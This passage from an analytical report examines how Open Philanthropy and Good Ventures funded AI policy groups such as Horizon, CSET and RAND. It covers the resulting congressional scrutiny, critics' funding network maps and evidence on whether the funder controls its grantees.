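- National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where Open Philanthropy had its donor-advised accounts, paid another $14.0 million. The filings don't show how much of that came from those accounts.
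- Vanguard Charitable, another sponsor of donor-advised funds, paid $3.4 million.
- The named foundations gave much less, such as $75,000 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and $25,000 from Maurice Amado.

If all of the $14.0 million came from Open Philanthropy's accounts, Open Philanthropy provided about 86% of Horizon's funding, and the effective number of funders was 1.3. If none of it did, the share was 40%, and the effective number was about 3.6, counting each sponsor as one donor. Either way, Horizon still relied heavily on its first funder. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the 2023 Good Ventures grant alone could have paid for more than four years at that rate.

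The program kept growing after the publicity. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, including some in Congress and the White House, and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort so far, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate*. The call for the 2027 cohort still offered placements with congressional offices and committees (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*). Horizon had raised the standard salary to $130,000 and added senior fellows, paid $190,000 or more, who could lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Host organizations still supervised and directed the fellows' work.

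The criticism continued. In June 2026 Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* listed Horizon among the programs that place technology experts in Congress, and noted complaints that such fellowships too often have links to the tech industry. In the same article, Kosar asked why Congress relied on outsiders for expertise when it could "just hire it itself". Congress had barely begun to do so. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit one.

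## 2023 to 2024: RAND, Georgetown's CSET and the first letters from Congress

Politico's October 2023 report also covered RAND and CSET, two research institutions that officials already consulted about technology. RAND has advised the US military and other government clients since the 1940s. CSET was only four years old, but it was part of Georgetown's foreign service school. Open Philanthropy had given both large grants, so critics could extend the charge from advocacy groups to institutions that advised lawmakers.

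Officials expect lobbyists to have an agenda, but they see researchers from RAND or Georgetown as experts and often invite them to speak. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, delivered his testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified to the same committee that day (CSET, 2023). In September, Murdick and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, appeared together before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Mitt Romney said afterward that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A senator who didn't know that RAND and Georgetown shared a funder could reasonably have counted them as two separate sources of advice.

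### CSET and its main donor

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the funder expected governments to make large decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organization, became the first director. Open Philanthropy already knew he shared much of its outlook and called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

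On the grant page, Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early. It added that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which could make an arms race more dangerous. Five years later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks tied to effective altruism of using their access to Biden's White House to promote such a race. If this is true of CSET, its work encouraged the attitude its funder had hoped it would temper. That would suggest CSET did not take orders from Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind about China in the meantime.

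Open Philanthropy had warned that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy still awarded CSET $38.9 million that August. It had also awarded $8 million that January, and its three grants to CSET totaled $101.9 million. CSET described the August agreement as a $42 million increase and expected the money to cover the years to 2025.

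The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation was CSET's main early alternative to Open Philanthropy, awarding $2 million in November 2019, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's funding can be estimated from these grants and the donor list in CSET's 2023 annual report, which gives a range for each donor's total gifts.

| Period | What the estimate compares | Open Philanthropy's share |
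|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Its $55 million and Hewlett's $2 million | 96% |
| 2019 to August 2021 | Its $101.9 million and Hewlett's $2 million | 98% |
| 2019 to 2023 | Its $101.9 million and the ranges for 12 other donors | 82% to 92% |
| 2025 | Gifts that donors made that year | Not on the list |

The first two rows omit a contribution of unknown size from a university network, and all the figures count grants in the year they were awarded. Even so, CSET's effective number of funders was about 1.04 in the period to August 2021, which is close to complete dependence on one funder.

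Murdick argued that this kind of funding gave researchers more freedom to choose important topics, because they did not have to produce short-term deliverables for a donor. That is plausible in the second year of a five-year grant but less reassuring in the fifth, when the director needs a renewal.

CSET's *Funding Policy* states that questions from policymakers and the staff's own judgment determine its research agenda. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and managers may require them to withdraw from a project. But CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register, so outsiders cannot check whether the system works.

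The same policy states that CSET does not advocate for policies. In its 2023 annual report, CSET nonetheless credited its research with helping to lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act, and noted that Biden's order on investment in Chinese technology reflected some of its recommendations. CSET influenced policy without lobbying. Open Philanthropy had set out to fund that kind of influence, and the critics objected to it.

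### From CSET to the White House

By August 2021 former CSET employees worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The best-documented case is Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts until June 2022, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also lets agencies borrow staff from universities.

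Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers, rather than a donor, therefore funded his position. In the Horizon fellowships, by contrast, the nonprofit itself paid the fellow.

The Examiner reported that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. This equals the founding grant plus the $42 million increase CSET announced, and is about $5 million less than the total in Open Philanthropy's records. But Buchanan's project was the part of CSET that Hewlett supported, so he depended less on Open Philanthropy than the figure for the whole center suggests.

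The article then suggested a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. The order of events weakens this argument. CSET published its best-known paper on AI chips before Anthropic existed, and about a year before the pandemic's chip shortages made headlines. Anthropic's support for the controls years later is poor evidence that one of its investors inspired them.

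Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged in its article that donors often support people who already agree with them. The records support a more modest criticism, that Matheny recruited from the think tank he had founded. Several of the people who made the administration's technology policy came from a small professional circle with one main donor.

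### RAND and Biden's executive order

Matheny became RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House, and Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money to spend at his discretion. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported gifts of $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October. Matheny divided that gift among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a research fund.

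If these are three separate grants, as their dates and purposes suggest, they total $26 million. Other totals differ because they include only two of the three. Politico counted the two spring grants, which come to $15.5 million, and Senator Ted Cruz later cited $16 million, the sum of the April and October grants.

RAND could have survived without the $26 million, because it takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government clients. If its annual income were $350 million, for example, the money would be about 7% of one year's income, or less than 4% a year if RAND spent it over two years.

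RAND's researchers nevertheless had direct contact with lawmakers on AI rules. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to people in the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network of policy groups, and wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it. He stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said this was because the document was not final.

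In December Politico reported that RAND had helped write the executive order on AI that Biden signed on October 30. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) summarized the finding in Politico's technology newsletter. RAND contributed mainly to the order's fourth section, which required companies to tell the government when they were developing very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report them.

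Politico's sources were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. RAND acknowledged making initial recommendations for some provisions. Hiday described this as ordinary work for an institution that researches important topics and shares its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

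Politico's researcher, whom the conservative site Liberty Nation quoted, described helping an administration write down its own priorities as "technical assistance". The researcher thought RAND had become an "influence operation" by suggesting key provisions first. That label is harsh, because government agencies ask think tanks for ideas as well as drafting help, but RAND's own account confirms that it made proposals.

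There is therefore good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's advice. Alstott was circulating a fairly complete proposal in the same month as the first grant, so the grant probably did not produce the views in it. It could still have paid for more people to develop and promote them.

### Funder share and influence

CSET's 98% share supports the claim that it depended on Open Philanthropy. It could not have grown so large so fast without Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and its leaders had good reason to keep Open Philanthropy satisfied. But the share doesn't show that any CSET report would have reached a different conclusion with another funder. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized AI's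 present harms.

The donor supplies only a few percent of RAND's budget, which is too little to support the same claim, but that figure understates the donor's weight in one part of the institution. A training program might get all its money from a donor who supplies 4% of RAND's budget, so a critic of RAND's AI work would need the program's own accounts.

Hiday said that RAND had strict guidelines to prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. RAND had also reviewed Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and considered him a "financially disinterested trustee". Such rules can stop a donor from changing a finding, but they don't stop it from choosing a chief executive whose judgment it trusts and paying for more of the work that person favors. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cited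 Matheny's record at CSET and in the White House as a reason for a later gift.

The critics had strong evidence that CSET depended on a single funder and that RAND had influenced a specific policy, the executive order. Accounts that treated the two institutions as part of a single network made RAND seem as dependent as CSET, and CSET seem as directly involved in the order as RAND. The two were easy to conflate because Matheny had led both and worked in the White House in between.

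### The House committee's letter

The first official reaction came on December 14, 2023, the day before Politico's article on the order. Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The letter concerned the AI Safety Institute that NIST was setting up. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers, who included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

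The members objected that NIST planned to fund outside research but had not announced a competition for the grants. They also questioned the quality of the field, writing that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and that experts disagreed even about how to define AI safety problems. These complaints would apply to a grantee regardless of who funded it.

Politico connected the dispute to Moskovitz and Tuna. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST was planning a research partnership with RAND, which it described as tied to tech billionaires and effective altruism. The headline turned a dispute about federal grant procedure into a story about a donor, though the procedural complaint was reasonable regardless of who funded RAND.

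NIST promised to respond to the letter "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired article that AIPressRoom reprinted. On December 19, NIST asked companies and outside experts for advice on standards for testing AI models. Wired could not tell whether the letter had prompted this request. The request opened the discussion to more groups but did not settle how NIST would award its grants.

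### Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further on July 1, 2024, when he began an inquiry into borrowed staff with letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. The agencies had met the executive order's early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles across the government, and Cruz wanted to know who had done the work.

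In a letter to the NSF published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked for the names, duties and written agreements of everyone working at the agency under the personnel act or similar programs. He cited Politico's October report and repeated a New York Post claim that Moskovitz was using the act to pay "his fellows" in AI posts at the National Security Council and two departments. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government.

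That conclusion treated a philanthropist's grants as if they were corporate payments. Buchanan's records, which became public almost two years later, show that an assignment under the act could also cost a donor nothing. But Cruz had a good case for disclosure. Agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, and the NSF's budget request covered 1,630 such positions without naming the organizations the people came from.

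On September 13, Cruz wrote to Matheny, asking RAND to explain its role in the order and identify staff who had worked on it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also requested the names of people at RAND who had been paid by another organization since January 2021, and a list of federal grants related to AI or misinformation. He gave RAND two weeks to reply.

Cruz's best evidence was a comparison of Alstott's September 2023 testimony with the order Biden signed the next month. He wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's policy recommendations. This fits Politico's account, although the administration may already have planned some of them. The letter was less accurate about the money, calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI when most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz also presented the order as part of a campaign to censor conservatives,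 a theme absent from the researchers' complaints that Politico had reported a year earlier.

In a third letter, on November 21, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to examine whether foreign organizations were illegally influencing US policy on AI. The letter focused on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, and did not mention Open Philanthropy, RAND or CSET (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

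Cruz relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. He treated the Centre as a foreign principal because it was based and led in Britain. Its staff had lobbied in Washington, and it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz wrote that the law's exemption for academic work did not apply to an organization that also advocated policies. He asked for the Centre's registration records and its communications with the department by December 12.

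The letter documented political activity and a foreign base, but no payment or instruction from the British government. The Centre denied wrongdoing, according to Digital Watch's *Senator Cruz questions foreign influence on US AI policy*.

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2024, so Cruz could ask for answers but could not compel them alone. After winning the election, Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the provisions that RAND had helped to shape. In July 2026, the request for a foreign-influence investigation was made again by Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican. He asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked nonprofits and hidden funding in AI policy, according to his office's announcement, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*.

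### The institutions' money since 2023

Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2024, again at Matheny's discretion. This was about a tenth of its 2023 giving.

CSET announced at the end of 2023 that it would diversify its funding. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the donors who gave that year, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The largest donors were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, each giving at least $1 million. The list doesn't prove that CSET had become independent of Open Philanthropy, because the 2021 grant was meant to last through 2025.

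The new gifts may also be much smaller. The minimum amounts on the 2025 list add up to about $2.4 million, while Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $14.6 million a year over seven years. The 2025 total could be far higher, since the top category has no upper limit. Hewlett's support did shrink, from $3 million over three years, awarded in 2022, to $275,000 over one year, awarded in October 2024.

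CSET's current list of all its donors is also less informative than the old one. In 2023 the top category was $100 million or more, and Open Philanthropy was the only donor in it. The top category now starts at $10 million, so readers can see that Open Philanthropy is the largest donor but not by how much.

CSET's other listed donors don't fit the picture of one liberal billionaire's network. They include the Musk Foundation, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, whose chips are subject to export controls that CSET studies. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025. Cruz had also criticized Schmidt, in his letter to the NSF, for paying for staff in Biden's White House. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, a year when Open Philanthropy was missing from the center's donor list.

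## 2023 to 2024: how critics built network maps from the public grants database

Politico and Senator Cruz had each traced a few grants to a few institutions. Other critics added up everything Open Philanthropy had given for AI safety and presented the recipients as one network, with Moskovitz at the top. They could do this in a few hours because Open Philanthropy published its grants in a file that anyone could download.

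### What the database shows

DataHub's copy of the file, *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has five columns, for the grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It has no column for the recipient's total budget, its other donors or the terms of the grant. Until 2025, most entries also had a page with a sentence or two on the grant's purpose.

No law required Open Philanthropy to publish its grants database. Its *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* described the organization's mission as giving effectively and sharing its findings so that anyone could build on them. The practice of publishing came from GiveWell, whose founders had wondered why large foundations wrote so little about their decisions and soon learned the reason. Open Philanthropy warned that everything it published could help or hurt its brand, and by 2016 it had decided to write less.

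In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy would now give reasons for only some of its grants, though it would still list the date, amount and recipient of nearly every one. Two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still only outlined the reasoning. He also worried that opponents could use details of a grantee's plans to prepare against it, and he named AI as a cause where some people would see the funder as alarmist or anti-technology. He used the word "transparency" less because he thought it suggested completeness, and preferred "openness".

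That compromise suited mapmakers. It gave them enough to connect a recipient to the funder and often too little to tell what the money was for. Later changes removed more of the explanation:

- **2023:** Open Philanthropy dropped most individual recipients' names but kept the amounts.
- **Mid-2025:** It stopped writing the short summaries.
- **After the renaming in November 2025:** Each of the grantmaker's funds got its own database. These list "the vast majority" of grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*.

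Unpublished grants are the harder problem for anyone using the data. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave three reasons for leaving a grant out: the grantee's safety, its privacy, and the chance that publicity would help its opponents on "contentious political issues". The missing grants are therefore more likely than the listed ones to be political. Good Ventures must still report its own payments on Form 990-PF, so only grants paid by another route can stay entirely out of public view. Sympathetic analysts also work with incomplete data. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for grant seekers, builds its totals from public records, and its author does not know how much the unpublished grants would add.

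### From a spreadsheet to a map

A mapmaker first filters the file for the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and adds up the grants to each recipient. The table lists these totals for seven Open Philanthropy grantees. They are examples, not a representative sample.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, which studies trends in AI | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | $2,000,000 | Research on AI safety |
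| University of California, Berkeley | $875,000 | A laboratory called InterACT, and a bootcamp on attacking AI systems to find their flaws |
| Good Ancestors | $580,236 | Advocacy in Australia for policies against catastrophic risks |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $441,613 | Building up the field of AI governance |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $212,510 | A website on AI risk scenarios, partly for policymakers |
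| ETH Zürich | $130,000 | A test of whether AI agents can defeat published defenses |

The grants total about $8.4 million. Open Philanthropy described only the Good Ancestors money, 7% of the total, as support for policy advocacy. Adding the governance center and the website brings the policy share to 15%. The two universities and Mila received 36%, for work such as the ETH benchmark, which Open Philanthropy described in purely technical terms. A map that sizes each circle by dollars would make Mila's circle more than three times as large as that of Good Ancestors, the group that lobbies for laws.

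Berkeley's InterACT laboratory also received a smaller grant through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so the names on a map can make one lab look like two organizations.

A more careful reader can sort the grants by purpose. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) spent "a few hours" with the database and found $28 million in grants for technical safety work in 2024. About 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. Such research can inform policy, since a law that requires safety tests needs someone to design them, but funding that design work is very different from funding lobbying for the law.

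The maps also show indirect funding. If Open Philanthropy supplies 60% of a regranting fund's budget, and the fund supplies 10% of a small nonprofit's, Open Philanthropy indirectly supplies 6% of the nonprofit's budget (60% of 10%). The map has the same unbroken line from Moskovitz to the nonprofit as it would if the share were 100%.

Mapmakers then add people. A line may represent a former job, a fellowship or a board seat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how donors' money had created a pipeline of talent into AI labs, think tanks and government. These connections are real and help explain how ideas travel, but they usually outlast the funding, so someone who left a funded think tank five years ago still counts as a connection.

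The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* applies this kind of mapping to Tarbell, a fellowship that pays reporters' salaries while they cover AI at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian. The article traces the money "up the chain" to "a left-wing tech billionaire". Tarbell says it gets a "significant part" of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so it may have other donors, and the newsrooms have their own editors and income. News organizations may still owe readers disclosure of who pays a reporter, which is a good reason to publish the funding link, but that link is a poor basis for attributing the reporter's articles to the billionaire.

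### Half a billion dollars, then $883 million

The best-known totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist organizations had given half a billion dollars to the "AI existential risk" field since 2014, and repeated the figure that month in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. The data came from the organizations' websites and two public grant collections, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

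The count covered funding meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, whether it went to a lobbying group or a computer science department. It excluded work on AI's nearer effects, such as those on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. That is a sensible way to define a research field, but Weiss-Blatt used the total to describe a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and a billionaire-backed influence campaign, and much of the money was not meant for campaigning. A complete count would also include Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, 6% of the half billion, although OpenAI's ChatGPT did more than any advocacy group to start the public debate.

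Adding up four funders' grants can also overstate the total in two ways. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, so a dollar that passed through both is counted twice unless the mapmaker removes the transfer. And some recipients of FTX's announced grants had to return the money after the bankruptcy. Unpublished grants have the opposite effect. Half a billion dollars is a reasonable order of magnitude for the field, but it can't be read as a lobbying budget.

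An update in 2024 raised the figure to about $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then wrote on X that both totals had omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The arithmetic is right, but it combines grants that funders had already made with an endowment, most of which a nonprofit may hold for years. If the institute regrants some of its endowment to groups already on the map, that money could also be counted twice.

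The correction also weakens the claim that one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for everything, because the $665 million came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy did not give all of the other $883 million, but even if it had, its share of the combined total would be 57%.

Other critics used similar numbers to make a different argument. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. AlgorithmWatch treats the sum as evidence that superintelligence draws resources on a scale that reflects its supporters' sense of urgency. This criticism holds if the money would do more good elsewhere, whether or not funders control recipients, so it is right to use a total that includes university research.

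In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used Weiss-Blatt's mapping work to attack a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Weiss-Blatt drew a new map in October 2026.

### Does the funder control its grantees?

The grants database is good evidence that groups share a funder. Weiss-Blatt put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funding at over 90%, and its share of CSET's early funding was even higher. To show that the groups are also under common control, a critic has to look at what the funder can do to a group that displeases it.

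A grant's written conditions do little to explain why critics saw it as a sign of influence. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND were to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quoted this detail from Politico as a sign of the network's reach, although such a grant gives the funder less control over the work than an ordinary project grant does.

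A board seat gives a funder more influence, because directors can vote on a nonprofit's strategy and dismiss its chief executive. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant. But one director can be outvoted, and OpenAI went on to build and sell the kind of system that worried its funder. Most grantees have no Open Philanthropy employee on their boards.

Grant renewal matters more for a group that gets 90% of its money from one funder. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that they turn down most proposals, for many reasons, and that outsiders usually guess the reason wrong. This is a fair description of grantmaking, but it also means that a rejected group can't tell whether it was turned down for its budget or its outspokenness. A cautious director might avoid criticizing the donors just in case. At least one person who makes grants in the field has publicly guessed that criticizing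 Moskovitz or Good Ventures hurts a group's chances.

There is little direct evidence of self-censorship. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the argument over AI in Washington, quoted an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought effective altruists had persuaded policymakers that extinction was likely without showing that the risk existed. The researcher asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". The article did not name the funder, so it is unclear whether the researcher meant Open Philanthropy, but the request shows that at least one expert was afraid to speak openly. People who keep quiet for this reason leave no record, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

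Disagreements among grantees are easier to find.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. According to Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, called for government action to stop Meta from releasing Llama 2. Ladish later changed position. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Palisade in 2024, according to a commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* who had investigated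 the grant. Open Philanthropy has also funded research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases open-weight models.

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an end to all large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centers. Nora Belrose, who led the research that Open Philanthropy funded at EleutherAI, argued the same year that even a pause would probably backfire.

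These cases rule out a single policy line that all recipients must follow, but they are weaker evidence about the groups that depend most on the funder. By the time of SB 1047, OpenAI's grant had been over for years, Karnofsky had left its board, and the company had billions of dollars from investors. EleutherAI had other supporters. A better test would be a group that got most of its budget from Open Philanthropy, opposed it on something its staff cared about, and then had its grant renewed. None of the three cases is like that. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that they fund hundreds of people who reject basic premises of their work, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. If so, the funder tolerates a good deal of dissent, although a researcher who doubts its premises does it less harm than a dependent think tank would by campaigning against its policies.

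### Do the groups speak with one voice?

By Weiss-Blatt's own account, the two most prominent warnings of 2023 had different backers. The Future of Life Institute, which Weiss-Blatt described as funded mostly by Elon Musk, organized the March letter asking for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety, which received money from Open Philanthropy, organized the later statement that compared the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Many who signed the March letter didn't believe AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

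The same message also appears where there is no donor. In December 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats from a founder of the protest group Stop AI, Weiss-Blatt wrote about the group's belief that AI would kill everyone. Its members were volunteers without a formal nonprofit, and Weiss-Blatt contrasted them with the rest of the field, "often well-funded" by Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. People evidently don't need funding to come to this belief, though money can pay for more people to repeat it in legislative offices.

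Weiss-Blatt's case for coordination draws on old forum posts. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a 2024 Techdirt article, quotes prominent effective altruists who thought the movement should recruit people with global poverty and introduce AI risk later. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that neither existential risk nor Open Philanthropy could be the movement's public face. The quotations show that influential people wanted to manage the movement's image and sometimes emphasized different priorities in public than they held in private, so the complaint about candor is legitimate. But several of the people quoted objected to the practice, and the article contains no instruction from Open Philanthropy to a grantee.

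Fortune (2025) noted that Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs, and quoted the writer Matthew Adelstein, who saw nothing like the monolithic machine that Sacks described. The number of entities is weak evidence against central control, since a hundred groups could follow one leader. But critics looking at the same funding disagree about whom the leader serves. Naked Capitalism, writing from the left, wrote that the network favored Silicon Valley, while The Dossier blamed a left-wing billionaire.

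The anonymous researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* gave a more convincing account of how funding shapes opinion, saying that policymakers were coming to accept extinction risk through repetition, with "that messaging constantly in your face". Repetition can have this effect even if every speaker is sincere and nobody coordinates them. A donor who pays for thirty sincere people to work in Washington has changed what lawmakers hear, and the grants database is a fair way to measure how much.

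### Why this funder was easy to map

Karnofsky foresaw in 2016 that opponents would use the information he published. He had less reason to expect that they could hide their own donors. The tax return of a 501(c)(4) group that opposes AI regulation shows the size of each gift but not who gave it, so a mapmaker cannot use it to link the group to its funders.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to map the critics of AI safety groups from their messages rather than from grants. After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that September drew wide attention to AI risk, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the charge that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups linked to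 the industry, including Alliance for the Future, a "dark-money group" that does not disclose its donors. Johnston concluded that the accusation of a paid messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's method does not support so strong a conclusion. Johnston picked the accounts because they had pushed the narrative, and posts are better evidence of who spread a message than of who paid for it. Some of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties. Without donor records, Johnston had to infer coordination from timing and affiliation, much as Weiss-Blatt had inferred it from grants.

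The difference in disclosure also doesn't exactly match the divide between industry and safety groups. Leading the Future, the industry's best-known political group on AI, is a super PAC and must name its donors, so reporters can trace its money to Andreessen Horowitz. On the safety side, some donors give through donor-advised funds, and Open Philanthropy withheld some politically sensitive grants. Moskovitz and Tuna were unusual in how much they disclosed by choice. If that choice mainly leads to a decade of hostile maps, the next large donor has a reason to give through a donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable instead, which would leave the public knowing less about who funds AI policy.

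Critics can reasonably reply to complaints about this asymmetry that a funder supplying 90% of an advocacy group's budget has power over it, however the funding came to light. Open Philanthropy published its grants so that others could learn from them, and it can't limit that use to people who approve. Johnston also accepts that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". A senator who hears from the Center for AI Safety should know about its main donor, and should know as much about who funds Alliance for the Future.

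## 2024: Good Ventures stops funding right-of-center groups

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the largest donor to AI safety, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, without naming them. That November, just after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, an Open Philanthropy official confirmed that the foundation also did not want to fund some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, which includes work by conservative, libertarian and Republican-aligned groups.

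### What is on record

Good Ventures said the June exits accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wrote that working on so many causes had "stretched us too thin" and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news in *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He apologized to the affected grantees and said staff would now face a higher bar for any grant that took up the foundation's limited attention.

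Commenters in the thread pieced together a list of areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. It included work on wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and the possible moral status of AI systems. Nobody listed right-of-center policy groups.

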